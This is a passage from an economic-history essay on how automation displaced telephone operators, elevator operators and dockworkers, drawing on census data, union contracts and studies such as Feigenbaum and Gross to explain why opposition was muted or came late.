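Opposition does not seem to explain the sixty-year delay. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace it to two other causes. AT&T had built its billing, prices, equipment and customer service around operators, and had to change all of them before the machines were useful. The machines also paid off only in large markets, so small towns waited until the technology improved or they grew. The Depression reduced investment, and wartime limits on copper stopped installations.

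### What happened to the entrants

Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could measure the effects. They dated each city's first cutover from a 1937 AT&T list and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because places of that size usually converted all at once. They compared the 261 that switched before the 1940 census with the rest.

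The event study used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to track white American-born women aged 16 to 25, comparing each city before and after its cutover to dial with cities that had not switched. It allowed trends to differ by age and city size because the spread of high schools, which kept more teenagers out of work in larger cities, could otherwise have looked like an effect of dial.

The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a cutover and did not recover. This eliminated nearly 2% of all the jobs held by young women of this group in the city. Because turnover was so high, 10% to 15% of the women in the largest cohorts might otherwise have taken one of the lost openings.

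Yet the share of young women in work barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points while the share who were operators fell by 0.66 points. School attendance and marriage did not change detectably either. Among young women who worked, the share in restaurant jobs rose by 0.81 points and the share in typing and secretarial jobs by 0.52 points, together offsetting most of the 1.51-point fall in the share who were operators. Much of the secretarial growth was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

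Among women aged 16 to 20, the share working in restaurants rose by 1.2 percentage points, and the typical pay of the occupations they held fell by about 2%. Women aged 21 to 25 more often moved into secretarial jobs that paid about as much as operator jobs, and the typical pay of their occupations did not fall measurably.

The employment estimate of 0.03 is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.43, so a fall as large as the number of lost jobs is unlikely but just within the usual margin of error. The wage evidence is weaker still, because the census did not record earnings until 1940, and Feigenbaum and Gross cannot rule out wage changes of 10% in either direction.

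The result also depended on the local economy. Employment among young women did fall after a cutover in cities where the first years of the Depression were most severe, and it fell more where the slump was deeper. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also created fewer replacement jobs for young women. Young women entering the workforce could find other work when employers were hiring, but dial service did nothing to create that demand. It saved less than an hour and a half a year per typical business telephone, and telephone rates usually went up.

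### What happened to the incumbents

To find out what became of women already working as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross followed individuals from one census to the next. Historians usually do this by matching names, which fails for women who changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their own ancestors. This let them trace 16,253 women who were operators in 1920 to the 1930 census, and 11,220 who were operators in 1930 to the 1940 census.

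They matched operators with working women of similar age, background and family status from the same neighbourhood of about a thousand people. They then tested whether the gap between operators and these neighbours differed in cities that switched to dial during the decade. A local slump that hurt all working women would therefore not count as an effect of dial. The table gives the results in percentage points, ten years after the first census.

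| Age at first census | Operators' lead over neighbours in still being an operator, no cutover | Effect of cutover on still being an operator | Effect on having any job | Effect on moving to a lower-paying occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.6 | −8.7 | −4.2 | +10.5 |
| 16–20 | 17.2 | −5.0 | −4.1 | +7.4 |
| 21–25 | 24.6 | −7.4 | −2.6 (not significant) | +12.5 |
| 26 and over | 39.5 | −13.9 | −6.6 | +9.0 |

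The switch to dial therefore displaced about a third of the women who would otherwise still have been operators ten years later. By then, roughly half of the displaced women had other work and the rest had none. Those with jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had. Very few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry (an effect of one percentage point) or to switchboards in hotels and offices. Some moved away, particularly those over 20. The losses were greatest among women over 25, who were most likely to have made operating a career.

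The linked sample contains only about 17% of the 1920 operators and 18% of the 1930 group. Feigenbaum and Gross gave extra weight to the kinds of women who were hard to link, and found that a cutover did not affect a woman's chance of being linked. But weighting can only correct for traits the first census recorded. People on FamilySearch mostly add their own ancestors, so women who never had children are less likely to appear, and career operators may well have been among them. If so, the estimates probably understate the harm.

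Because of the ten-year gap, the figures also miss temporary losses, such as those of a woman who was out of work for a year and then found a job as good as her old one. They include operators who had left for their own reasons long before their city switched, so the effect on the women still at the switchboard on the night of the change was probably larger.

Ethel Best studied displaced operators in two cities for a 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor. Feigenbaum and Gross summarise the results for 78 women a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had taken back 18, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 worked elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices, seven on private switchboards and four in factories. The remaining 27, about a third, had no job. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.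 Best also reported that the telephone companies asked local businesses to help find the women work, so the companies evidently thought the dismissals needed careful handling.

### Why high turnover did not protect them

In cities without a cutover, about a quarter of operators remained after ten years. If 40% had left each year and every operator had been equally likely to leave, fewer than 1% would have remained. Operators who were 26 or older at the start were more likely to have stayed. So the average turnover rate reflected many women who left within a year or two and a smaller number who meant to stay, much like the mixed workforce in the previous section.

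Suppose that 25 of an exchange's 100 operators stay for good and the other 75 each have a 53% chance of leaving every year, so that overall annual turnover is 40%. After a three-year hiring freeze, 33 remain. If the machines leave work for 20, the company has to dismiss 13, not the two that the simple formula gives. Even if it dismisses the newest first, at least five of the 13 are women who had planned to stay.

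A hiring freeze was also impractical. The exchange needed all its operators until the night of the cutover and only a fraction of them the next morning. If the company had stopped hiring two years earlier, calls would have gone unanswered. It could have kept the surplus operators after the cutover and waited for them to leave, but at 40% turnover that would have cost about 1.7 years of wages for each job it cut, and more if some never left.

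A third possibility was to fill vacancies with temporary staff during the two or three years of preparation. At 40% turnover, attrition would have left only 22 of every 100 operators permanent after three years, and the company could have dismissed the 78 temporary ones on the agreed date and kept nearly all the others. Many women would still have lost their jobs that night, but they would have known in advance that the work was ending.

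AT&T's companies do not seem to have shielded their permanent staff completely. If temporary workers and ordinary departures had absorbed the whole cut, incumbent women over 25 would not have been 14 points less likely to be operators a decade later. But the companies did keep many experienced women. The census counted 182,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a fall of 16%. In that decade the number of young, white, American-born women among them fell by about 60%, from 108,000 to 42,000, while the number of older ones rose from about 60,000 to 92,000. Some of this shift happened because the women of 1930 grew older in a decade when few people could afford to quit.

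Attrition therefore absorbed much of the job loss nationally, mostly because companies hired fewer young women. It worked less well in individual cities, where automation replaced operators overnight.

### Where opposition appeared

Newspapers reported nearly every cutover, partly because subscribers needed to know when to start dialling and partly because readers were curious about the machines and the operators. The coverage was not always sympathetic. Feigenbaum writes in Broadstreet that in 1925 the *Indianapolis Star* headed its story "Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger" and reassured readers that 25 of the city's 250 displaced operators would soon be married, nine of them on the day after the cutover. The census data show no clear effect of the switch to dial on marriage, except perhaps a small one among single operators over 25.

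The operators' unions were in no position to resist. Operators in some cities had organised before 1920, and some had gone on strike, but employer-sponsored company unions replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s, just as dial was beginning to spread. Early unions did not keep dial out. Cities where operators had unionised by 1920 were about nine percentage points more likely to have dial by 1940 than similar cities without a union, when the average for all cities was 13%. Perhaps managers were keener to automate where they had faced a union, but Feigenbaum and Gross treat the link as weak, and city size mattered far more.

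Regulators could have objected, since a telephone company needed approval before switching to dial, but the rules tended to favour mechanisation. Regulators limited AT&T's profit to a given return on its capital, so a company that bought expensive equipment could ask for higher rates. Companies usually did so when they introduced dial, and subscribers paid more while doing part of the operator's work themselves.

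This irritated some powerful subscribers. On 22 May 1930 Senator Carter Glass of Virginia asked the US Senate to have dial telephones removed from its side of the Capitol and its office building within 30 days. In his resolution, which the Congressional Record (1930) prints in full, Glass argued that dial telephones were harder to use, made senators do the work of operators, and had not made the service any faster. The resolution does not mention the operators who had lost that work.

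The operators' jobs came up once in the debate, when Joseph Robinson of Arkansas remarked, apparently with irony, that dial was "a great conservation measure" because it led to the discharge of employees. Glass said he objected to that too, and also to becoming "one of the employees of the telephone company without compensation". Clarence Dill of Washington wanted to go further and ban dial by law throughout the District of Columbia. Glass hoped the company would take the resolution as a warning and stop voluntarily. The Senate passed the resolution without dissent.

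The senators mostly complained as customers and made little of unemployment, though earlier that day Alben Barkley of Kentucky had put into the Congressional Record a lobby group's statement that there might never have been so many Americans out of work. Shortly before the deadline, some of the younger senators turned out to prefer dial, and the telephone company offered telephones that worked both ways. Glass accepted the compromise, which ended the dispute by giving each senator a choice. The Senate had come closer to banning dial telephones than anyone else in this history.

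Later in the Depression, Congress held hearings on unemployment caused by technology. They included a warning, which Feigenbaum and Gross quote from a 1940 source, that telephone service would soon be "thoroughly and completely mechanized". Dial service kept spreading, but full mechanization was still nearly forty years away.

A joint committee of Congress published *Automation and Technological Change* in 1956, after most of the telephone network had switched. Feigenbaum takes the report's reliance on economic growth as a sign of how little policymakers had thought about displaced workers. The results for entrants give that reliance some support, since young women found other jobs where local demand was strong. There is much less support in the results for incumbents, who lost out even though most of the cities in the study were not in a severe slump when they switched.

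In remarks he labels speculative, Feigenbaum adds that the operators were left "to the mercy of their benevolent employers" and that most had to fend for themselves, despite the company's talk of retraining. Census data support the point about retraining. His impression that there was no policy response is based on a few documents, and a historian who searched state legislatures and union archives might find more opposition than he did.

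### Why there was so little protest

High turnover is the explanation for the muted protest that best fits the idea that attrition defuses backlash. A 19-year-old woman who expected to leave within two years had little reason to fight for a job that might last thirty. Only the minority who saw operating as a career had much to lose, and they were scattered among colleagues who did not. This would also explain why incumbents could suffer real losses without much protest. If so, however, turnover reduced the number of people with a grievance, and the companies faced little protest more because of the kind of women they had hired than because of any gradual reduction in staff.

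The growth of office and restaurant work probably mattered more for entrants. A school-leaver who became a typist had little cause to resent the dial telephone, and may never have known that she would otherwise have been an operator. If these other jobs were the main reason why there was little protest, protest should have been stronger in cities where the Depression had removed them. Congress worried more about mechanisation in the 1930s than before, which fits, but nobody has measured protest city by city as Feigenbaum and Gross measured employment.

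National numbers may also have hidden severe local losses. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. Employment grew because people were making so many more calls, even though a third of AT&T's telephones had switched to dial by 1930. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, a page on an engineering history site, puts the peak in the late 1940s, at more than 350,000 operators working for AT&T. That figure may not be comparable with the census figures, but it suggests that for the first thirty years of dial, a national campaign to save the occupation would have had trouble showing that it was disappearing.

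The operators' youth and sex reduced their political weight. Nearly half of the linked sample was aged 16 to 20, below the voting age of 21, and American women had gained the vote nationally only in 1920. Many people assumed that a working girl would soon marry and stop earning. This assumption, which underlies the Indianapolis joke, gave employers and politicians a reason not to treat her dismissal as a serious loss. They might have responded differently to men who lost long-held jobs, but the telephone case cannot show this because almost all the operators were women.

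Weak unions are an equally plausible cause, but harder to separate from the other causes than it seems. High turnover makes any union difficult to sustain, since members leave before they build up much experience or savings for a strike. Operators still organised in some cities before 1920, so turnover did not make organising impossible. If those unions had survived, they could have bargained over transfers, notice and severance pay, as the dockworkers' unions later did when containers arrived. The independent unions disappeared before most of the cutovers, so there are no cities with strong unions to compare with the rest.

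AT&T also had the advantage of controlling the timing. Its regional companies decided when each exchange would switch, one city at a time. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The women who lost their jobs in Lawrence could not strike alongside those in Lowell, who still had theirs and may not have known when their turn would come. The local company was also almost the only employer of operators in a town, and it chose whom to transfer or rehire, so women who hoped to be chosen had good reason to stay quiet. Operators could not move to a rival that still used switchboards, as workers in a trade with many employers sometimes can.

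Together these conditions largely defused the backlash, even though the replacement was sudden. A delayed backlash had nearly sixty years to develop before the last exchange switched, but AT&T's delays in that time came mainly from cost, the Depression and the war. The case is evidence against the claim that abrupt displacement always provokes effective opposition. It is much weaker evidence that attrition prevents opposition, because the operators were young, mostly lacked independent unions and could find other work when the economy was growing. Any of these factors might have kept protest small under a different employer.

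## Elevator operators: replacement one building at a time

AT&T chose when each city's telephone operators would lose their work. Elevator operators had thousands of separate employers, and in New York they had a union that could shut down the business districts. Machines still eliminated their occupation more completely than that of telephone operators. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) checked which of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 census had disappeared by 2010. He attributed only the disappearance of elevator operators mainly to automation, according to Quartz. Another 32 occupations, such as boarding-house keeper, disappeared because demand fell, and five, such as telegraph operator, because their technology became obsolete, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*.

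Complete disappearance is a demanding test, because an occupation that has lost 80% of its jobs to machines still counts as existing. Most machines take over only part of a job, and employment can even grow if lower prices bring in enough customers. Automatic elevators took over all the driving, which left operators with watching who came in and helping people with their bags. Much of the opposition to automatic elevators concerned those tasks.

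### Why the job outlived the technology

The first elevator operators controlled the car's speed and direction by hand, stopped it level with the floor and worked the doors. Few owners wanted passengers to do this. John H. Clark designed an early alternative, a push-button control for hydraulic elevators, in 1886, according to the trade magazine Elevator World. From the 1890s, owners of private houses and small apartment buildings installed elevators that needed no operator.

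Riders had to follow eight steps, which Gray lists in *The History of Operatorless Elevators*: press a button to call the car, open the doors, get in, close the doors, press a button for the floor, open the doors on arrival, get out and close the doors again. The car answered one call at a time and could stop level with the floor only if it travelled slowly. These limits were tolerable in a small apartment house but would have caused long queues in an office tower where everyone arrived at nine o'clock.

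In the 1920s engineers at the manufacturer Otis solved part of the problem. Their "collective control" system stored every call and picked up all the passengers going in the same direction, and a new levelling device let fast cars stop accurately. For busy buildings, however, Otis still sold a version with an operator, who closed the power-driven doors with a lever. The version without an operator had doors worked by hand, perhaps because power doors of the time were unsafe unattended. Some buildings used operators at rush hours and buttons for the rest of the day. The potential savings were already attractive. J. G. Morgan of Otis estimated in 1927 that an apartment house with two elevators running day and night spent about $4,000 a year on four operators.

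Automatic doors followed in 1948. In 1950 an oil company's building in Dallas got the first operatorless elevator, according to the engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted by The Health Care Blog, though he presumably means the first modern one. Time's *Goods & Services* reported on an Otis system in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois, that Otis said made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. The system sent more cars up in the morning and more down at quitting time. It cost only 2.5% more to install than elevators with operators, so the decision for anyone putting up a new office building depended almost entirely on the operators' wages.

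Riders were slower to accept the change. Gray recalled in an interview quoted by Gizmodo that some stepped into a car, saw nobody at the controls and walked out. *The New Yorker* expected owners to keep operators in their new automatic cars until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing", according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. For a time, then, some automatic elevators still had operators. Owners of older buildings would also have to replace working equipment, at considerable cost, before they saved any wages.

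### How quickly the operators disappeared

The number of elevator operators rose for half a century after push buttons appeared, because cities put up tall buildings faster than owners automated elevators. The table uses counts from the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*.

| Census | Elevator operators | Average change per year since the last census |
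|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 | |
| 1910 | 25,000 | +7% |
| 1920 | 41,000 | +5% |
| 1930 | 68,000 | +5% |
| 1940 | 87,000 | +2.5% |
| 1950 | 97,000 | +1% |
| 1960 | 77,000 | −2% |
| 1970 | 37,000 | −7% |

The 1950 figure of 94,000 uses the definitions of the 1960 census, and the change for the 1950s is calculated from it. That decade's decline of 2% a year was slow enough that retirements and deaths might have covered most of it. Attrition could have covered even the 7% annual decline of the 1960s if landlords had stopped hiring.

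The number of operators seems to have fallen faster in New York. The union leader Thomas Shortman estimated that it dropped from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in November 1963 (Realtime 1960s, *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, 1963), a fall of 71%, or about 9% a year. If the rate was steady, New York lost about 22,000 operators in the 1950s, but the census shows a loss of 17,000 for the whole country. Either much of New York's loss came after 1960, or the union and the census counted different people.

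### How they left

The cut within a single building could be much more abrupt than 9% a year. In 1963 the Empire State Building employed 100 operators for 74 elevators. Its managers planned to spend $2 million installing 58 automatic cars between that December and the end of 1965, and to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. By the attrition formula, 41% of the operators would have had to leave each year to avoid dismissals. If 10% had left each year, 81 would have remained after two years, and the managers would have had to dismiss 46.

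Other landlords could in principle have hired the operators the Empire State Building dismissed. Suppose 10% of New York's 35,000 operators left the trade each year. That would open 3,500 posts in the first year, while landlords who were automating removed about 3,200. If the remaining landlords filled their vacancies only with displaced operators, the occupation could shrink by 9% a year without forcing anyone out. But no single landlord had a reason to organise this, so the union would have had to do it.

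New York's building workers belonged to Local 32B, now 32BJ SEIU, whose contracts still cover job losses from elevator automation. 32BJ SEIU's *2020 Commercial Building Agreement* (2020) lets employers cut staff when they introduce new technology if they give the union four weeks' notice and can show that the work no longer exists. Workers who lose their jobs because an elevator becomes automatic get two weeks' pay after five years of service, rising to 11 weeks after 25 years, which is one or two weeks more than for other staff cuts. The employer has to offer the money to the longest-serving workers first, and dismisses the newest only if nobody accepts. The agreement mentions pay changes before February 1966, so some of its wording probably dates from the 1960s, but the terms of the 1950s may have been different.

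The same contract allows, but does not require, the union and the landlords to set up an "Automation Employment Pool". Long-serving workers who lose their jobs to automatic elevators shortly before they qualify for a pension would get preference for vacancies in other buildings. The pool would be close to the citywide matching that attrition needed, but it would cover only people near retirement.

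The union therefore won some protection for the operators with the most to lose, at little cost to landlords. Eleven weeks' wages is far less than the 3.4 years of wages per job that the imaginary clerks' office paid by waiting for attrition. No study seems to have followed elevator operators from census to census, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone operators, so it is hard to say how old the dismissed operators were or how many became doormen and porters.

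### The strikes

Elevator operators were unskilled but "in a key position", according to an early organiser's oral history at the Reuther Library. They used that position to strike several times before automatic elevators were common. Local 32B formed in April 1934 and that November went on strike at about 400 buildings in Manhattan's garment district, winning union rights there and thousands of new members, according to 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*. A strike in February 1935 was for higher wages, shorter hours and union recognition, according to Papers Past's *New York Strike*. In March 1936 more than 10,000 people stopped work for two weeks. They returned to 2,500 buildings after the landlords agreed to arbitrate wages and hours and the union dropped its demand for a closed shop, in which employers hire only union members, according to Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936).

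The largest strike came in 1945. Union members voted for it in May by 6,780 to 199, according to Keller's "Trade Union Notes" (1945) in the socialist newspaper *The Militant*. They walked out on 24 September after a long dispute over whether building owners would accept contract terms recommended by a panel of the War Labor Board, a federal wartime agency. *Working Class New York* (Freeman, 2021) puts the number of strikers at 15,000, including doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers as well as elevator operators.

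More than 1.5 million people stayed at home or milled around in the streets. A quarter of a million garment workers also stayed out because of an unwritten rule against crossing picket lines. One estimate put the cost to the economy at $100 million. When an insurance company's building brought in strikebreakers, Evelyn Wensel, a 20-year-old operator from the Bronx, slapped and punched her replacement, leading to the strike's first arrest. After five days, Governor Thomas Dewey persuaded both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers. The union says the settlement also included a ban on discrimination and a ten-year peace agreement.

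The strike was over a contract, though popular accounts sometimes treat it as a revolt against automatic elevators, which Freeman notes were rare at the time. Parziale (2021) attributes the strike's force to solidarity between workers in different trades. The strike drew so many people because operators were still indispensable.

The timing and location of automation count against Gizmodo's claim that driverless elevators replaced operators because of the strike. The country had more operators in 1950 than in 1940, and New York still had 35,000 five years after the strike. Early installations of the new system were in Dallas and Evanston, and manufacturers said in 1953 that Chicago had the most automatic elevators in office buildings. A ten-year peace agreement should also have made New York landlords less afraid of another strike.

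The strike may still have encouraged landlords to automate. Those who had seen their buildings empty for a week had a good reason to want elevators that ran without staff, and higher wages made conversion pay off sooner. Comparing orders for automatic elevators in cities with and without strikes could test this. Without that comparison, the simpler explanation is that landlords bought automatic elevators when manufacturers could offer ones that worked in busy buildings.

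### Tenants, crime and rent control

Chicago's operators campaigned directly against automatic elevators. In 1953 Martin Dwyer, president of a local union with 4,000 operators and starters (the staff who directed elevator traffic), appealed to office and apartment tenants, according to Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953). He argued that the machines would not lower anyone's rent, and that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment houses. Some operators had limited police powers and carried badges.

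This was a weaker method than a strike, since it relied on persuading customers who could soon do without the union's members. Some passengers were afraid, though, and in New York in 1963 some young women waited for half a dozen other passengers rather than board an empty car. No police figures showed that automatic elevators had increased crime, and landlords found cheaper remedies than keeping an operator in every car. In some newer buildings, the doorman watched the elevators from the lobby through television cameras.

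Tenants had more influence where the government controlled their rents, because a landlord who wanted to remove a service needed permission. In *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver* (New York Supreme Court, 1957), the rent administrator had allowed the owner of a 20-storey luxury building on Park Avenue with 111 apartments to convert two passenger elevators, subject to ten conditions. The owner went to court over two of the conditions, which required a lobby attendant in addition to the doorman and indicators on every floor showing where the elevators were.

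Justice Thomas Aurelio upheld the requirement for an attendant. The operators had helped guard the lobby, announce guests, deliver mail and assist tenants with packages, and Aurelio thought a single doorman could not do all this and his own work. Without an attendant, tenants would lose protection that the law treated as an essential service. Aurelio struck down the requirement for indicators, which would have cost almost $4,000, because tenants had never had them with manual elevators. Cases in 1952 and 1953 had already established that the administrator could attach conditions of this kind.

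The rule protected tenants, but it also saved jobs. A later order went further, letting a landlord convert only if the former operators became doormen and the number of employees stayed the same, according to Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can Replace Manually Operated Elevator with Automatic Elevator*. The tenants appealed anyway because they thought the building would be less safe. Such conditions removed much of the financial reason to automate, but they applied to rent-regulated apartments, not to the office towers where operators had been most powerful.

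### Why a strong union did not stop the change

The union had power because elevators could not run without its members. A landlord who had switched to automatic elevators could keep them running through the next strike, so each conversion weakened the remaining operators. Their bargaining position was strongest in 1945, when automatic elevators were still too rare to be a bargaining issue. If the union kept to the peace agreement, it could not strike over them until 1955, when several cities already had them. Dockworkers could still close a port while containers were being introduced, and they got much better terms for accepting the machines.

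The large number of employers also made resistance harder, though this is easy to exaggerate. New York's landlords had bargained jointly with the union in 1936, so it could have asked for a citywide limit on conversions. But each landlord decided separately when to convert. To stop the Empire State Building from dismissing 65 people, the union would have had to ask thousands of members elsewhere to give up their pay while their own jobs seemed safe.

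Many of those members had nothing to fear from automatic elevators, because Local 32B also represented porters, doormen and maintenance workers, whom buildings still needed after converting. A dismissed operator could hope for one of these jobs. The union could also survive the loss of its operators, whereas a union of operators alone would have had to fight for the occupation or disappear with it. Local 32B later recruited office cleaners, security officers and airport workers. When The New York Sun's *Today’s Elevator Operators May Do More Than Just Push Buttons* described the few operators left, the union represented 28,000 workers in residential buildings and did not track how many of them ran elevators.

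The slow pace probably helped landlords too, more by spreading out dismissals than by sparing incumbents. By Shortman's figures, New York lost about 1,900 operators' jobs a year, or 160 a month, across thousands of buildings. Landlords would have cut some of those jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. That is a small number to organise around compared with the 15,000 people who walked out together in 1945.

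This case also does little to support the view that a slow decline only postpones the backlash. By 1963 the occupation was clearly ending, and New York's operators had plenty of reason to object. But only 10,000 were left, many buildings no longer needed them, and their union leader was predicting that within ten years the elevator man would be "a thing of the past".

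## Dockworkers: shrinking the workforce by paying it to accept machines

Container cranes, unlike automatic elevators, still needed operators, and the dockworkers' unions had a large say in who got those jobs. On both US coasts, employers paid the unions to accept machines and let most of the surplus jobs disappear as men retired or left. The unions became much smaller but survived, and were still bargaining over automation in 2025.

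### How containers changed the work

Before containers, men hoisted barrels, bales and crates between ship and dock in slings. In New York the union contract set a minimum gang of 20, with eight men in the hold, four on deck and eight on the dock. Stowe, in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, reports that when the US Department of Labor studied the port in 1963 and 1964, investigators found all 20 men busy only when cargo coming off the ship needed sorting on the dock. Otherwise two dockmen could do the work of eight. On most piers four of the six spare men could move to the hold, but on some they were not allowed to, so all six were idle. On some piers, an employer with a single car to load had to pay a specialist car checker for eight hours.

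Gangs on the Pacific coast had a similar custom called "four on, four off". Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes four men working in the hold while the other four drank coffee and played cards.

These rules made more sense to the men than to the employers. Companies hired longshoremen, as Americans call dockworkers, by the day, so a gang that finished early was out of work sooner. Stowe traces the rules to the men's attempts to gain some job security. The rules were therefore worth money to both sides, so the union could sell them.

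Containers removed most of the cargo handling. According to Greenwald's *The Political Economy of Containerization*, loading or unloading a ship could take hundreds of men weeks in 1950, but by 1975 dozens of men did it in hours. Annual figures for the Pacific ports in Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979) clearly show the change. The tonnages count all general cargo and a fifth of dry bulk cargo, such as grain.

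| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Longshore hours (millions) | Hours per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 1.20 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 0.85 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 0.50 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 0.21 |

The labour needed for each ton fell by 82% in 17 years, but there was more work in 1966 than in 1960 because trade grew faster than productivity. Hours fell steeply only later, by 19% in 1970 alone. This timing matters for judging the bargain that the Pacific union struck in 1960, since the machines did not reduce total work for several years.

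### The 1960 agreement on the Pacific coast

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) represented the Pacific dockworkers. By 1957 its president, Harry Bridges, and other leaders had decided they could not hold off machines forever. Keesling reports that they saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo and feared the government would impose worse terms if they refused to change. In 1959 the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association, put $1.5 million into a fund for the men. It also promised to keep the registered workforce at its 1958 level, less normal attrition, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977).

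The full bargain followed on 18 October 1960, in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers gained much more control over the work. The 2,100-pound limit on sling loads now applied only where men still built loads by hand. Longshoremen no longer had to set palletized cargo down on the pier and restack it on another pallet before it went onto the ship. The minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four, with two or four more when they handled cargo piece by piece. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator decided.

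The union kept a ban on speeding up individual workers and its exclusive claim to cargo work on the dock. An employer could decide that a task was unnecessary, but needed the union's written agreement to give it to anyone except longshoremen. That clause mattered little to employers in 1960, but it became important when later machines changed what the work was.

In return the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, which brought the fund to $29 million. One part of the fund guaranteed weekly earnings, which the union set at 35 hours' pay. The other paid for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement, and death and disability benefits. A man who retired after 25 years could collect $7,920. Employers could not use the new methods as a reason to lay off fully registered men.

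The employers limited their risk. The earnings guarantee applied only if new methods reduced the work, not if trade declined. If the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. For each day of an illegal strike, the employers could withhold up to $13,650, their entire daily contribution. They were paying for labour peace as well as changes to the work rules, and they knew the maximum cost in advance.

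The money was only for "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, "minus attrition", so when a registered man retired, his claim on the guarantee ended and nobody inherited it. Probationary workers, known as Class B men, and casual workers got no share. The union and the employers jointly restricted recruitment, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics credits with easing the effect on the regular workforce. The agreement therefore protected registered workers by closing the trade to many newcomers, much as the imaginary office protected its clerks by not hiring more.

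Some longshoremen objected to this. Carlsson reports that more than a third voted against the agreement and that younger workers were sharply critical. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the San Francisco docks, said that one generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited. Men wrote "Bridges Loads" on pier walls, referring to the heavier slings.

Employers also paid little compared with what they saved. Carlsson puts the savings at about $200 million over the life of the contract. Keesling's method, which multiplies the hours saved since 1960 by each year's hourly labour cost, gives about $160 million for 1961 to 1966. The men's $29 million was between a seventh and a fifth of the savings. This comparison is only a rough guide to who did better, because it leaves out the cost of new equipment, which employers paid, and general wage rises, which the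 men received.

The guarantee turned out to be cheap because there was plenty of work. When the contract ended in 1966, the union had enough money left to pay a bonus of about $1,223 to each of 8,726 men, a total of $10.7 million and more than a third of the fund. The agreement brought peace, since there was no coastwide strike between 1948 and 1971, but for most of the 1960s it protected the men against a loss of work that had not yet happened.

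### The 1966 renewal and the 1971 strike

The two sides renewed the bargain for five years in July 1966, and the employers promised another $34.5 million. The union dropped the earnings guarantee and raised the lump sum to $13,000 for men who retired at 62 with 25 years of service. Keesling writes that a man who qualified but kept working lost $83.33 of it each month, up to $3,000. The parties were now paying men to leave instead of to stay, which raises the natural leaving rate in the attrition formula.

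The second agreement was a worse deal for anyone not close to retirement. Dockworkers in Northern California voted overwhelmingly for it, but those in Wilmington, Portland, Seattle and Tacoma voted against it. By Keesling's method, employers saved about $730 million in labour costs from 1967 to 1971, so the second fund came to roughly 5% of the savings. Hourly pay rose by 90 cents over the contract, which made up some of the difference.

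On 1 July 1971, after hours worked had fallen by a fifth in a year, about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. The strike closed the ports for 134 days in total, with a break when President Nixon obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets a president suspend a strike for 80 days. The dispute centred on containers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*. The union wanted a full week's work or pay, no more cuts in gang sizes, and the right to pack and unpack containers, work that companies were giving to warehouse workers in the Teamsters union. It also wanted to stop employers from choosing their own crane drivers, known as "steady men", instead of taking whomever the union's hiring hall sent.

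The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to Class B men, although employers limited their liability to $5.2 million a year. Employers also agreed to pay a tax on containers that other workers packed near the port, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal within months. Carlsson thinks the final terms differed little from the employers' initial offer. The next contract, in 1973, allowed the registered workforce to shrink only through normal attrition, unless both sides agreed otherwise.

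This is a reasonably good example of a delayed backlash. Opposition was weak while trade was growing and became effective when the men ran out of work. But the strikers had limited aims, bargaining over what they would get for accepting the machines and who would do the remaining jobs. They did not try to remove the cranes, and after 1972 Pacific coast ports kept handling more cargo with fewer people.

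The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. That is about 2% a year, slow enough for retirements and deaths to cover much of it. Hours fell faster, by about half between 1960 and 1975, so the men needed a guarantee even though nobody was laying them off. The Los Angeles Times' *Longshore Workers Seeking an Even Keel* reports that employers also handled later cuts through early retirement and attrition.

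The two funds totalled $63.5 million, or about $12,600 for each job that disappeared. At 1966 labour costs, this would have paid for about 2,100 hours, roughly a year's work. The clerks' office, which waited for people to leave, paid 3.4 years of wages for each job. Employers were also liable for the later pay guarantee, which came to $28 million over three years in the 1975 contract, or about $800 a year for each registered worker.

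### New York's guaranteed annual income

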